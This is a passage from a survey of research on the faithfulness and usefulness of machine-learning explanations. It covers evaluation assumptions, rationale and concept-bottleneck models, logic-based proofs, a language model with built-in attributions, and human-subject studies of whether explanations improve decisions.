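By 2020 there were many tests but no agreed definition of what they tested. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that the tests rested on three assumptions, which they described but did not endorse.

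Some tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method is then unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same predictions. For example, Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models gave nearly the same outputs as the original model with very different attention. Measures of a surrogate model's fidelity rely on the same assumption.

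The assumption is false if "the same predictions" means the same on a test set. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. On popular datasets, a model could often get the answer right after seeing only one of the two sentences. Such a model could match one that compared both, and then fail on examples written differently.

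Two models can give the same output for every possible input but compute it differently. One lender's model might add up the contributions in our loan table, while another's looks up the answer in a list of precomputed scores. Each feature still has the same effect on the result in both models. The assumption can therefore be reasonable for feature attributions, which should be the same for both, but wrong for explanations of the models' internal steps, which should differ.

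Wang and Wang built a case where the right explanation depends on the question being asked. They took a simple digit-recognition model, whose contributions anyone can read off, and changed it so that the top-left pixel added the same large amount to every digit's score. The model's choices stayed exactly the same. The corner pixel is now the largest contribution to the score for 7, so it belongs in an explanation of why that score is so high. But it doesn't help explain why the model chose 7 rather than 1, because it adds equally to both scores and cancels out.

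**On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.** Researchers use this to test whether explanations are stable. They change the input slightly without changing the output, and if the explanation changes, they count that against the explanation method. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this is hard to do with text, since words can't change by tiny amounts.

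Testing for stability can also penalise a correct explanation. A lender might check only the debts of applicants with less than two years in their job, and only the payment record of everyone else. Suppose two applicants each have heavy debts and a missed payment, but one has been in her job for 23 months and the other for 25. Their forms are nearly identical, yet the lender would refuse the first for her debts and the second for the missed payment. Models with sharp internal boundaries like this may be common, and for them a stable explanation would sometimes be false.

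Heatmaps and the deletion tests that check them assume, roughly, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. The pair of two-input models breaks this assumption, because A's contribution depends on whether B is present. Measuring the effect of deleting a whole rationale at once avoids part of the problem, because it allows for interactions between the words in the rationale, which ranking words one by one does not.

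As the first section explained, people's opinion of an explanation can't measure its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg added that evaluators shouldn't use *gold labels* either, which are the answers that people have marked as correct. When a model gets something wrong, a faithful explanation should show the bad reasons behind its answer, but a test based on the right answer tends to reward explanations that give good reasons.

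Wang and Wang's digit model shows what can happen otherwise. A popular test called the Pointing Game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box that people have drawn around the object. Before the change to the corner pixel, the model's exact contributions passed 100% of the time. Afterwards they passed 0% of the time, although the explanation was as accurate as before and the model's accuracy was still 79.51%. (ROAR arguably bends the rule too, since it measures accuracy against the correct labels.)

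Another rule was to distrust claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" until somebody has tested them, and attention was their main example.

They argued for measuring faithfulness by degree, as described in the first section, after seeing researchers prove one method after another unfaithful by counterexample. Their argument is stronger because the tests rely on weak assumptions. When an explanation fails a stability test, for example, the fault may lie with the method or with the test, and we can't tell which from one failure.

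### Testing the tests on highlighted text

If each measure has its own blind spots, it helps to see where several of them disagree. Sun compared three ways of highlighting text, using two language models on two tasks: checking claims against evidence, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For a claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, they might look like this:

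- single words, such as "Rodney", "California" and "USA";
- pairs of words, one from the claim and one from the evidence, such as "USA" and "California";
- pairs of phrases, such as "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County".

Sun scored each of the three kinds of explanation on faithfulness, agreement with human highlights, simplicity, and how well it helped an observer predict the model's output. Because the number of highlighted words varies between the kinds, Sun adjusted the comparison for it.

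Pairs of phrases scored best on most measures, including agreement with people. But they did poorly on comprehensiveness, where single words did best. Deleting the highlights that most resembled people's changed the model's output less than deleting single words did.

This trade-off has at least two possible explanations. Phrases contain filler such as "the most" and "in the", which people highlight but which may have little effect on the model, so a phrase uses up some of its allotted words on less important ones. Or the models may depend on scattered words that no person would pick out, in which case a faithful explanation should look less human. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which is right. Either way, choosing highlights for their resemblance to human ones would have meant choosing less comprehensive ones.

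A second study by Sun used questions where the model's answer shows which source it used. For example, a model might have learned in training that the answer to a question is "Havana" and then be given a document in which the answer is "Accra". If the model replies "Accra", it must have used the document, and a good explanation should highlight that word. In a harder version, two documents give conflicting answers, and the explanation has to identify the one the model used.

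Across five models and four datasets, highlights that scored well for faithfulness were not necessarily good at this. Widely used gradient-based methods did poorly. A new method, MechLight, did best in most cases. It uses signals from the attention components that carry information from the documents. The position of the relevant passage and the length of the text affected all the methods.

This kind of test comes closer than deletion to having a known right answer, and it leaves the input intact. But it covers only cases where the model repeats a fact from a document, which is a small part of what language models do. Also, a program that just marked the model's answer wherever it appeared in the documents would probably score well, even though, like the edge detector, it wouldn't examine the model.

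## Models built to explain themselves, and explanations with proofs (from 2019)

Tests of faithfulness are hard to interpret because nobody knows for certain what an opaque model did. A model that people can read directly removes that doubt. Rudin (2018; journal version 2019) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that for such decisions, including those on bail, parole and medical treatment, people should use readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones.

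### Why an approximation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates most of what the first one does. A perfect imitation could replace the original, so if we still need the opaque model, the explanation must be wrong about some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and a defendant can't tell whether his is one of them.

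Close agreement doesn't show that two models use the same features, either. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race helped predict them even after accounting for age and criminal record, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS doesn't seem to be linear, and that age and criminal record are correlated with race. Race could therefore help the linear model predict the scores even if COMPAS never used it. COMPAS may still treat black defendants worse, but a surrogate model can't show how.

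Other explanations leave out too much. Rudin shows two nearly identical heatmaps for one photograph, one highlighting the evidence that it shows a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute.

Complexity also makes mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

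Rudin's alternative is a model that fits in four lines:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this model and COMPAS had similar rates of both kinds of error. It looks like one of MYCIN's rules, but an algorithm called CORELS found it in the data, by searching for the list that minimises

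share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. It found the best possible list for this data in under a minute.

Rudin suggests that, for some high-stakes decisions, the law could ban opaque models wherever a readable one performs just as well. A weaker rule would make sellers report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

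### Accuracy, size and an untested label

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models predict less well, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to read the results helped more, because it let the team find and correct errors in the data. Iser, in *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery*, argues that models such as decision trees do predict less well, because they can only divide cases at sharp cutoffs and easily learn chance patterns in the training data.

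Rudin's evidence is more detailed, but it comes mostly from the kind of data that favors her argument. COMPAS is also a weak model to compare against, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin notes that it would probably count as readable if its owner published it. Her comparison is therefore a good argument against secrecy, but weaker evidence about complex models trained on data. Short lists of rules are not enough to generate conversation in English, and for photographs Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages. She claims only that some forms of interpretability are possible there without losing accuracy.

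Readable models can also become too large to read, as when a random forest combines a thousand decision trees. Iser cites research showing that even in a single tree, the path a case takes often includes conditions that weren't needed to reach the answer, which can make the explanation wordy. A small model doesn't guarantee understanding either. In the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment, seeing the exact decision rule made people's judgements worse.

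Rudin's opening argument also has a gap, because it applies only to explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. "Your postcode lowered your score by 0.10" describes only one decision, and it can be exactly true even if nobody could read the model in full.

A model may not be interpretable even if its builders say it is. Anyone can check Rudin's four lines, but many later designs that are also called interpretable make only one step of a neural network visible.

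### Highlighting first, then predicting

In 2016 Tao Lei and colleagues introduced a two-part design for text models. A *selector* processes the whole text and picks out some words as the rationale. A *predictor* receives only those words and produces the answer. If the selector highlights "dull" and "waste" in a film review, the predictor can't have used any other words in the review, so researchers considered the rationale faithful by construction.

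*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) showed why this guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Developers usually train the selector and predictor together and reward them for correct answers. This training doesn't prevent the selector from computing the answer itself and encoding it in what it highlights. For example, it could highlight words near the start of a positive review and near the end of a negative one, or commas for one answer and full stops for the other. The predictor would still use only the highlighted text, but that text wouldn't explain the answer.

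To see whether this might happen, they trained another model to guess the answer from the positions of the highlights alone. For news articles in four categories, where chance is 25%, it was right 35% to 42% of the time, depending on the design. For one model of film reviews, it reached 69%, where chance is 50%. They note that this doesn't prove the predictors used the positions. Reviewers may simply put praise and complaints in different places.

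Holvoet (2025), in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, ran a sharper test. The task was to say whether Wikipedia text supports or refutes a claim, which should be impossible without reading the claim. Holvoet trained models of this type with a penalty for highlighting any word of the claim, until they highlighted none. On the validation data, the best of them still did well:

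| Model | Text available for the final answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | Claim and documents | 0.93 |
| Ordinary model trained without claims | Documents | 0.53 |
| Selector and predictor | Highlights with no words from the claim | 0.82 |
| Ordinary model trained on full texts | The same highlights | 0.49 |

The last model may have failed partly because it had not been trained on such short fragments of text. But the second model, trained on the documents alone, barely beat chance, so the successful predictor must have got its information from the selector.

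The penalty encouraged this behaviour, but some models developed it without the penalty. Among models trained in the usual way, the share of the claim that they highlighted ranged from 2% to 94%, depending on the random numbers used to start training. Some that highlighted only 2% to 4% were still about 85% accurate.

Holvoet also tried a remedy that penalises the pair when the predictor's output differs from an independent model's output for the same highlights. The gap in accuracy between the best pair and the independent model shrank from 0.07 to 0.01 when models could highlight 20% of the text, but grew from 0.03 to 0.12 when the limit was 10%. Each figure comes from a single run, so it is hard to say how well the remedy works.

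A selector can mislead even without sending the predictor a hidden code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine this review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it decides that this one is negative. But it has also learned to imitate the highlights that people give, and people avoid such reasons, so it passes "disappointed" to the predictor instead. The predictor answers "negative", and the reader thinks the model simply misinterpreted that word.

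These models also tend to be less accurate than models that use the full input. In the comparisons that Jacovi and Goldberg collected, the increase in errors ranged from 0% to 199%.

### What readers take a highlight to mean

In Jacovi and Goldberg's view, the trouble is that readers draw conclusions from a highlight beyond the bare fact that the predictor saw it. People explain behaviour by intentions as well as causes, and they do the same with machines. They are likely to take a highlight in one of two ways:

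- as a summary, which somebody made before deciding and which contains what the decision needed;
- as evidence, which somebody picked out afterwards to support a decision already made.

A selector that makes the decision without the reader's knowledge provides neither. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want explanations both to describe the model's steps correctly and to match what readers will assume about those steps. They reject the easier fix of training the model to highlight what people find convincing, because readers want to understand the decision, and a model trained to persuade may present a good reason in place of the bad one it used.

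Their solution changes the order:

1. **Predict.** The predictor reads the full text and gives its answer.
2. **Select.** The selector looks for a highlight that supports this answer.
3. **Verify.** The predictor reads the highlight alone. The highlight counts only if the answer stays the same.

The selector can no longer influence the answer, and accuracy doesn't suffer because the predictor processes the full text. The reader can safely treat the highlight as evidence. To make the check meaningful, Jacovi and Goldberg also trained the predictor on randomly highlighted texts, so that fragments would resemble its training data.

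The check guarantees sufficiency but not comprehensiveness. Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim that the highlight contains everything the predictor used, but the missing guarantee leaves more room for error than they suggest. In the film review, "disappointed" would probably pass the check, since a predictor given only that word will output "negative", yet the reader would still not learn about "Iran".

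Many highlights can pass, so Jacovi and Goldberg use a contrastive explanation to choose among them. Their model had misclassified a business story about faulty Siemens mobile phones as science and technology. They first found the longest part of the story that the model would classify as business, which was everything except the headline. Then they looked for the smallest addition that would change the category back to science and technology. Any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" and "Users" was enough, which shows a developer that a single word in the headline can outweigh the rest of the story.

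### Concepts as a middle step

A *concept bottleneck* uses ideas instead of words as the visible step. The first part of the model scores the input on concepts that people have named, and the second part calculates the answer from those scores, usually as a weighted sum. A lender's model might read an applicant's bank statements, score her on "saves regularly" and "borrows heavily", and add up the weighted scores. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced these models in 2020. Training them requires examples labelled with the concepts by people or another program.

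Here, too, the first part can pass on information that its scores aren't supposed to contain. If the shops on the bank statements reveal where an applicant lives, training may push the "saves regularly" score slightly up or down depending on the neighbourhood, because that helps to predict who repays. The explanation "You scored low on saving" would then give the correct score but mislead the applicant, because the score also reflects where they live. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. Changing the score changes the output exactly as the explanation predicts, so a test that only changes scores would miss the problem.

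Koh and colleagues reduced this leakage by training the first part separately and giving the second part the correct labels during training. The first part is then not trained to encode extra information in the scores to improve the second part's predictions.

### Guarantees from logic

Logic-based explanations use the gap in Rudin's argument by stating something exactly true about one decision without simplifying the model. A program translates the model into logical formulas, and a solver proves the statement.

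Iser describes two kinds of explanation. An *abductive explanation* is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. A *contrastive explanation*, in this field's narrower sense, is a minimal set of features that could change the output if their values changed. "Minimal" means no feature can be dropped from the set.

Take the refused loan applicant from the first section. Keep her income and job tenure as they are, and let each of the other three features be either at her own value or at average:

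| Features at her own value | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, missed payment, postcode | 0.18 | Refuse |
| Debt, missed payment | 0.28 | Refuse |
| Debt, postcode | 0.30 | Refuse |
| Debt | 0.40 | Refuse |
| Missed payment, postcode | 0.43 | Refuse |
| Missed payment | 0.53 | Approve |
| Postcode | 0.55 | Approve |
| None | 0.65 | Approve |

Every row that includes her debt is a refusal, so her debt alone guarantees the result. Her missed payment and postcode together guarantee it as well, since both rows that include the pair are refusals. Neither is enough alone. She therefore has two abductive explanations:

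- "With your debts, we would have refused you whatever your payment record and postcode."
- "With your missed payment and your postcode, we would have refused you whatever your debts."

To get approved, she must break both guarantees. She can do this by changing her debt and the missed payment, or her debt and her postcode, the same two pairs that reversed the refusal in the first section. Iser notes that, in general, each contrastive explanation is a minimal set containing at least one feature from every abductive explanation, and vice versa.

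Abductive explanations also distinguish the pair of two-input models that had identical Shapley values. The model that needs both inputs has only one abductive explanation, A and B together, while the model for which either input is enough has two, A alone and B alone.

The guarantee depends on which values the other features may take. If her income could also rise without limit, a high enough income would break both guarantees, and every abductive explanation would have to include income. A solver may also have to check combinations of values that no real applicant has.

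Computation is a more serious limit, because finding even one explanation of either kind is NP-hard for random forests and similar models. Modern solvers can often find one anyway, and Iser reports that two exact methods for such models ran faster than Anchors, a popular method that estimates sufficient conditions by sampling. For a large neural network, one workaround is to fit a random forest to the network's behavior near the case and prove properties of the forest. The proof is exact, but it is about a surrogate model, so Rudin's objection applies again.

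A decision may also have far too many explanations, each too long. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least ten of 20 possible faults, and an applicant has all 20. Any ten of them guarantee the refusal, so the refusal has 184,756 abductive explanations with ten reasons each.

Iser therefore treats selection as a problem for the solver as well, using criteria that mostly come from the research on human explanation:

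- **Size.** Prefer the set with the fewest features. For the loan, this picks the debt.
- **Generality.** Prefer the set that also explains the most other cases in the data.
- **Anomaly.** Prefer the set that explains the fewest, because people look for unusual causes.
- **Contrast.** Prefer what separates this outcome from a named alternative.

Generality and anomaly can conflict as criteria for choosing an explanation. Iser suggests letting the solver handle several goals at once, but somebody still has to decide how much each one matters. This decision matters in the applicant's case because a lender that always gives the shortest proof will mention her debt and never her postcode, and an auditor who checks the proof will find no mistake in it.

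Iser points out that if an explanation of a diagnosis is proved exact but conflicts with what doctors know, the fault must be in the model. This assumes that the model was translated into logic correctly, which must be checked separately.

### A language model with built-in attributions

Madsen and colleagues tried to build explanations into a language model from the start. They work at the company Guide Labs, under Julius Adebayo, who led the sanity checks on heatmaps. They define an attribution as faithful if it meets two conditions:

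- **Agreement.** The scores predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when somebody changes the model's input or internal values.
- **Validity.** Training prepared the model for those changes.

The second condition addresses the problem of broken inputs, which affects both SHAP and the deletion tests. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained their model, Steerling-8B, to fill in blanks. Masked words appeared throughout its training data, so an input with a word masked resembles the inputs it was trained on.

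They score the words of a prompt with Integrated Gradients, along a path from the mask to the real word. The model was trained on both ends of that path, but not on the points between them, which are blends of a mask and a word. It seems doubtful that the method meets the second condition at those points.

The model also has a concept layer just before its output. Madsen and colleagues first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used a separate model to label over a trillion tokens of training text with them. The layer splits the score of each possible next word into three parts:

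score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

The model learns the unlabelled concepts on its own during training, and there are about three times as many of them as labelled ones. Suppose a word's score of 6.0 is the sum of 3.5, 2.0 and 0.5, and a concept called "tourism" contributes 1.2 of the 3.5. Removing that contribution and holding everything else fixed lowers the score to exactly 4.8.

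This exactness is partly true by definition. The remainder is whatever the concepts fail to account for, so the parts would add up even if the concepts were useless. Madsen and colleagues recognise this problem, and randomly switched off the remainder during training to make the model rely more on the concepts. In the finished chat version, the concepts supplied 89% of the total, using the absolute values of the contributions. That figure includes the unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't measure how much the named ones explain.

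Madsen and colleagues tested whether the names are right. They showed people lists of words typical of 100 concepts. People said the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and called them incoherent in 17%. In a second study of 34 concepts, people rated the library's names 3.98 out of 5 on average and names written by other people 3.50. These studies tested the names against the training text. To test them against the model, the researchers had another language model compare each name with the words that the concept promotes most, and the average match was 3.81 out of 5.

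Leakage remains possible because the network before the concept layer reads the whole text and can choose a word before scoring any concepts, much as a selector can choose an answer before highlighting. Training included a penalty for overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts, but the measured overlap rose from 1.55 to 2.86 when Madsen and colleagues turned the model into a chatbot. They say their guarantees cover particular attributions and don't make the whole network understandable.

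One early failure supports their second condition. They expected to steer the model's writing by strengthening a concept inside it. After the main training run, this made the text noticeably less fluent, and they could not activate some rarer concepts at any strength they tried. The model had never been trained with such changes. Short periods of training with them improved both the fluency and the steering, and barely affected the model's other abilities.

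The concept layer accounts for about 4% of the model's 8 billion parameters, and the share would shrink in a larger model. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the layer, across a thousandfold range of computation. They conclude that the layer puts models at a small disadvantage that stays the same as they grow. The measures of interpretability improved with model size.

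Steerling-8B compares less well with other open models of similar size. Before chat training, it averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, while six other models averaged between 48.2 and 67.3. After chat training, it averaged 33.6 on six benchmarks, while five others averaged between 27.9 and 55.4. The other models had used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the gap can't all be due to the concept layer. Measuring fairly how much the concept layer lowers scores would require an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data with the same computation.

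## Testing explanations on people (from 2020)

Madsen and colleagues asked people whether the concepts in Steerling-8B had sensible names, but not whether the concepts helped anyone to do anything. That is common. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers relied on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation instead:

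| Level | Who takes part | Task | Example for the loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users | The real one | Loan officers review refusals with and without explanations |
| Human-grounded | Anyone | A simplified one | Online workers predict whether the model will refuse an invented applicant |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A stand-in for quality | A program counts the reasons in each explanation |

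The top level takes the most resources, but it directly tests whether an explanation serves its purpose. Evaluation at the bottom level takes the fewest because it uses stand-ins such as an explanation's length, but a short explanation is only better if people do better with short ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore thought researchers should use stand-ins mainly after experiments with people had supported them.

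### Asking people to predict the model

For the middle level, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested asking people which of two explanations is better, or testing *simulatability*, which is how well someone who has the explanation can predict the model's behavior. In *forward simulation*, people get an input and an explanation and say what the model will output. In *counterfactual simulation*, they also get the output and say what edit to the input would change the output.

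Asking people to predict what the model will do, rather than which explanation they prefer, gives answers that can be checked against the model. For example, someone who believes "Your income was too low" will expect a modest raise to get our applicant her loan, but it won't. Counterfactual simulation would also reveal the problem with the two models that had identical Shapley values, because people given only those values would have to guess what paying off the debt would do.

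However, people can pass a poorly designed simulation test without understanding the model. LIME's output includes a predicted probability, which nearly reveals the model's prediction. And since most models are usually right, people can do well by guessing the correct answer. In the forward test in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) addressed both problems by explaining one set of cases, testing people on another, and choosing test cases so that the model was wrong on half of them.

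They recruited 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The forward test had four stages:

1. Students studied 16 cases with the model's predictions but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new cases, without looking back.
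3. They studied the same 16 cases again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the same new cases again.

In the counterfactual test, students saw a case, the model's prediction for it and an edited version of the case. They predicted the model's output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

Hase and Bansal tested LIME, Anchors, a "prototype" method showing a similar known case, a "decision boundary" method showing a series of edits that flips the prediction, and a combination of all four. The table gives the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points. The first two columns of figures and the last two divide the same responses in different ways.

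| Method | Film reviews | Census data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the 11.3 and the 9.5 were statistically significant, and with 20 comparisons we would expect about one such result by chance. But most of the margins of error were around 9 or 10 points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The study is better evidence that the methods don't help a lot than that they don't help at all.

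In one failure, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive and the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", negative. Anchors had identified "bittersweet" as enough for a positive rating, but that explanation doesn't cover sentences without the word. Only 7 of 13 responses to this item, across all the methods, were right.

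Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had made its prediction. On the census data the combined explanations came second with 5.1, although they had improved accuracy by only 0.3 points. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that a higher rating went with a better prediction. (Later researchers replaced the students with language models, which, according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), can bypass the explanations.)

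### Better decisions, or just more agreement

A doctor or judge wants to know when to follow a model's advice, and predicting the model is rarely the real goal. Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations helped people decide when to follow the advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that an explanation can raise people's scores without helping them judge the advice, if the AI is more accurate than they are. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores, and using the AI alone would have raised accuracy further.

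Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks where the AI was about as accurate as people. The tasks were judging beer and book reviews and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They recruited 1,626 online workers, and about 100 completed each version of the experiment. Some worked alone, while others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Most of these also saw an explanation, which for the reviews was usually a set of words highlighted by LIME. The workers earned a bonus that they couldn't get just by copying the AI.

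On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI alone got 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence got 89%, better than either alone. People who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer got 88%. On the other two tasks, people with AI help also did better than people or the AI alone, and explanations again brought no significant improvement.

For beer reviews and LSAT questions, the averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Following an AI system's wrong advice is called *over-reliance*. For book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews and so learned to be wary of it.

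No automatic method gave reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so one of the researchers wrote them, partly from a preparation book. Every answer, right or wrong, got a supporting argument. When the AI was wrong, people therefore read a competent human defence of its mistake, unrelated to how the AI had reached it. This tested the effect of plausible explanations rather than faithful ones. The LIME highlights were meant to be faithful, but they did no better.

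The usual definition of over-reliance also has a flaw. Jessica Hullman (2023), writing on a statistics blog, imagines someone who correctly judges that an AI is more likely to be right than she is and follows it, but the AI turns out to be wrong. Most researchers would count that as over-reliance, although it was the best decision available to her. This makes it hard to say how much reliance is too much. The flaw matters less for Bansal and colleagues' main finding, because a useful explanation should increase people's acceptance of right answers more than their acceptance of wrong ones.

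### Nonsense explanations and human highlights

If plausible reasons increase agreement, made-up ones might too. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last. After answering, participants saw a supposed AI's predictions, which the researchers had rigged to be right half the time. Half the participants also got an explanation that ChatGPT had written based on a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

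When the AI disagreed with them, people in both groups changed their minds only 8% of the time on average. Ten people without explanations did so at least once, compared with seven with explanations, but the difference was not significant. People with explanations reported slightly more trust in the AI, but only 31 of the 80 filled in that questionnaire.

The nonsense explanations did no measurable harm in this study, perhaps because people had already committed to an answer. But most of those who commented on the explanations found them plausible. Some explanations included praise for the singer's delivery, which the AI supposedly had no access to, and nobody pointed this out.

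Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, compared highlights made by people with highlights made by software. They first had 40 people answer questions about short texts and either highlight the words that supported their answers or explain them in writing. The human highlights overlapped little with those that two automatic methods produced for a language model. Another 136 people then judged whether answers were right, with different groups seeing different explanations. Half the answers were wrong, and everybody was told that an AI had produced both the answers and the explanations. These are the results for the highlights:

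| What people saw with the answer | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Highlights from Integrated Gradients | 81% |
| No highlights | 79% |
| Highlights from layer-wise relevance propagation | 73% |
| Highlights made by people | 72% |
| Only the answer itself highlighted | 72% |

People rated the human highlights 1.2 points more helpful than those from Integrated Gradients, on a five-point scale. Yet people shown the Integrated Gradients highlights had the highest accuracy in the table. The differences in accuracy weren't significant, and with about 15 people in each group the study could only have detected a large difference, so Integrated Gradients' lead may have been due to chance. Pafla and colleagues speculate that its odd highlights made people read more carefully.

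Whether the AI's answer was right mattered far more. Across all groups, including those who saw written explanations, people accepted 95% of the right answers but rejected only 52% of the wrong ones. People who trusted the AI more also did worse, partly because the study used an AI that was wrong half the time.

### Explanations next to the evidence

In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues let people check an AI's verdicts against its sources. Their 208 participants each assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. A language model rated each claim true or false and gave its level of certainty. One group also read the model's reasons for the verdict, another read its reasons for being certain or uncertain, and a control group read only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty. All three groups could click to open the two documents the model had used.

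In early trials, participants had to say whether each claim was true, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues therefore asked participants to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, and limited them to five minutes per claim.

Even so, participants said they used the evidence in 68% of their decisions and the AI's explanation in 52%. The second figure includes the control group, which received an explanation with no real content. In the two groups with real explanations, the figure was about 60%. People who read about the model's uncertainty used the evidence and the explanations about equally.

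The explanations made no significant difference to whether people followed the AI:

| | Reasons for verdict | Reasons for uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the prediction when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the prediction when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |

The explanations did affect how much people checked. In the control group, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups. Warren and colleagues think the explanations often gave people enough information. The difference is still a little worrying, because a reader who skips the documents has to rely on the model's account of what they contain.

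Warren and colleagues also suggest that access to evidence helps people assess the AI critically. That may well be true, but the experiment didn't test it, because every group had the evidence.

### Useful highlights that say nothing true

An explanation can improve people's decisions without giving them any information about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system from the first section, which highlights random words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong, is an example.

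Suppose the model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and gets 80 out of 100 right. The explanations highlight words when the model is right and commas when it is wrong. A user who has worked this out accepts the answer when she sees highlighted words and picks the opposite when she sees highlighted commas, so she gets all 100 right. But every highlight is false, since the model doesn't base its answers on those words or commas.

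The highlights are a disguised signal of when to trust the model. A confidence score gives the same kind of signal openly, which may be why explanations added so little to it in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Real explanations could contain a weaker version of the signal by accident, for example if a model's highlights look more scattered when it is about to make a mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any link between how convincing an explanation looks and whether the model is right will improve users' results, however unfaithful the explanation is.

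The trick would even work on the simplest kind of forward simulation. Someone who can see that a review is positive and that its commas are highlighted can deduce that the model predicted "negative". The trick wouldn't work in Hase and Bansal's tests, because in the forward test the new cases come without explanations, and in the counterfactual test people already know whether the model's original prediction was right.

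A faithful explanation isn't necessarily useful either. In the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment, people who saw the algorithm's exact decision rule, a completely faithful explanation, were worse at judging its decisions than people who didn't.

Researchers therefore have to test the two properties separately. If a company shows that its explanations improve doctors' diagnoses, it has a good reason to use them, but that result doesn't justify telling patients that the explanations reveal how the system reached its conclusions.

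### Why the results are so weak

These studies are typical. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which adding explanations to AI advice did not significantly improve people's decisions. Pafla and colleagues cite another with the same result, though it found only nine suitable studies. Small samples may hide some real benefits, but this is less likely in Bansal and colleagues' study, which had roughly 100 people per condition.

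Bad explanations may not be the only problem. Many popular methods did fail the tests of faithfulness described earlier, and an explanation that misreports the model can hardly help people find its mistakes. But if that were the only problem, exact explanations should do better, and the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment found the opposite. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) also reports that studies comparing readable models with after-the-fact explanations of opaque ones found no significant difference in people's decisions.

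Or perhaps the explanations were badly chosen. Nobody in these experiments got an explanation that took account of what they already knew or were likely to get wrong. The closest thing was a version of Bansal and colleagues' experiment that added an argument for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in the cases where it was unsure, as the researchers had hoped, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. That is one simple rule for selection, so it leaves the question open. (Later experiments, covered in another section, chose explanations for each user.)

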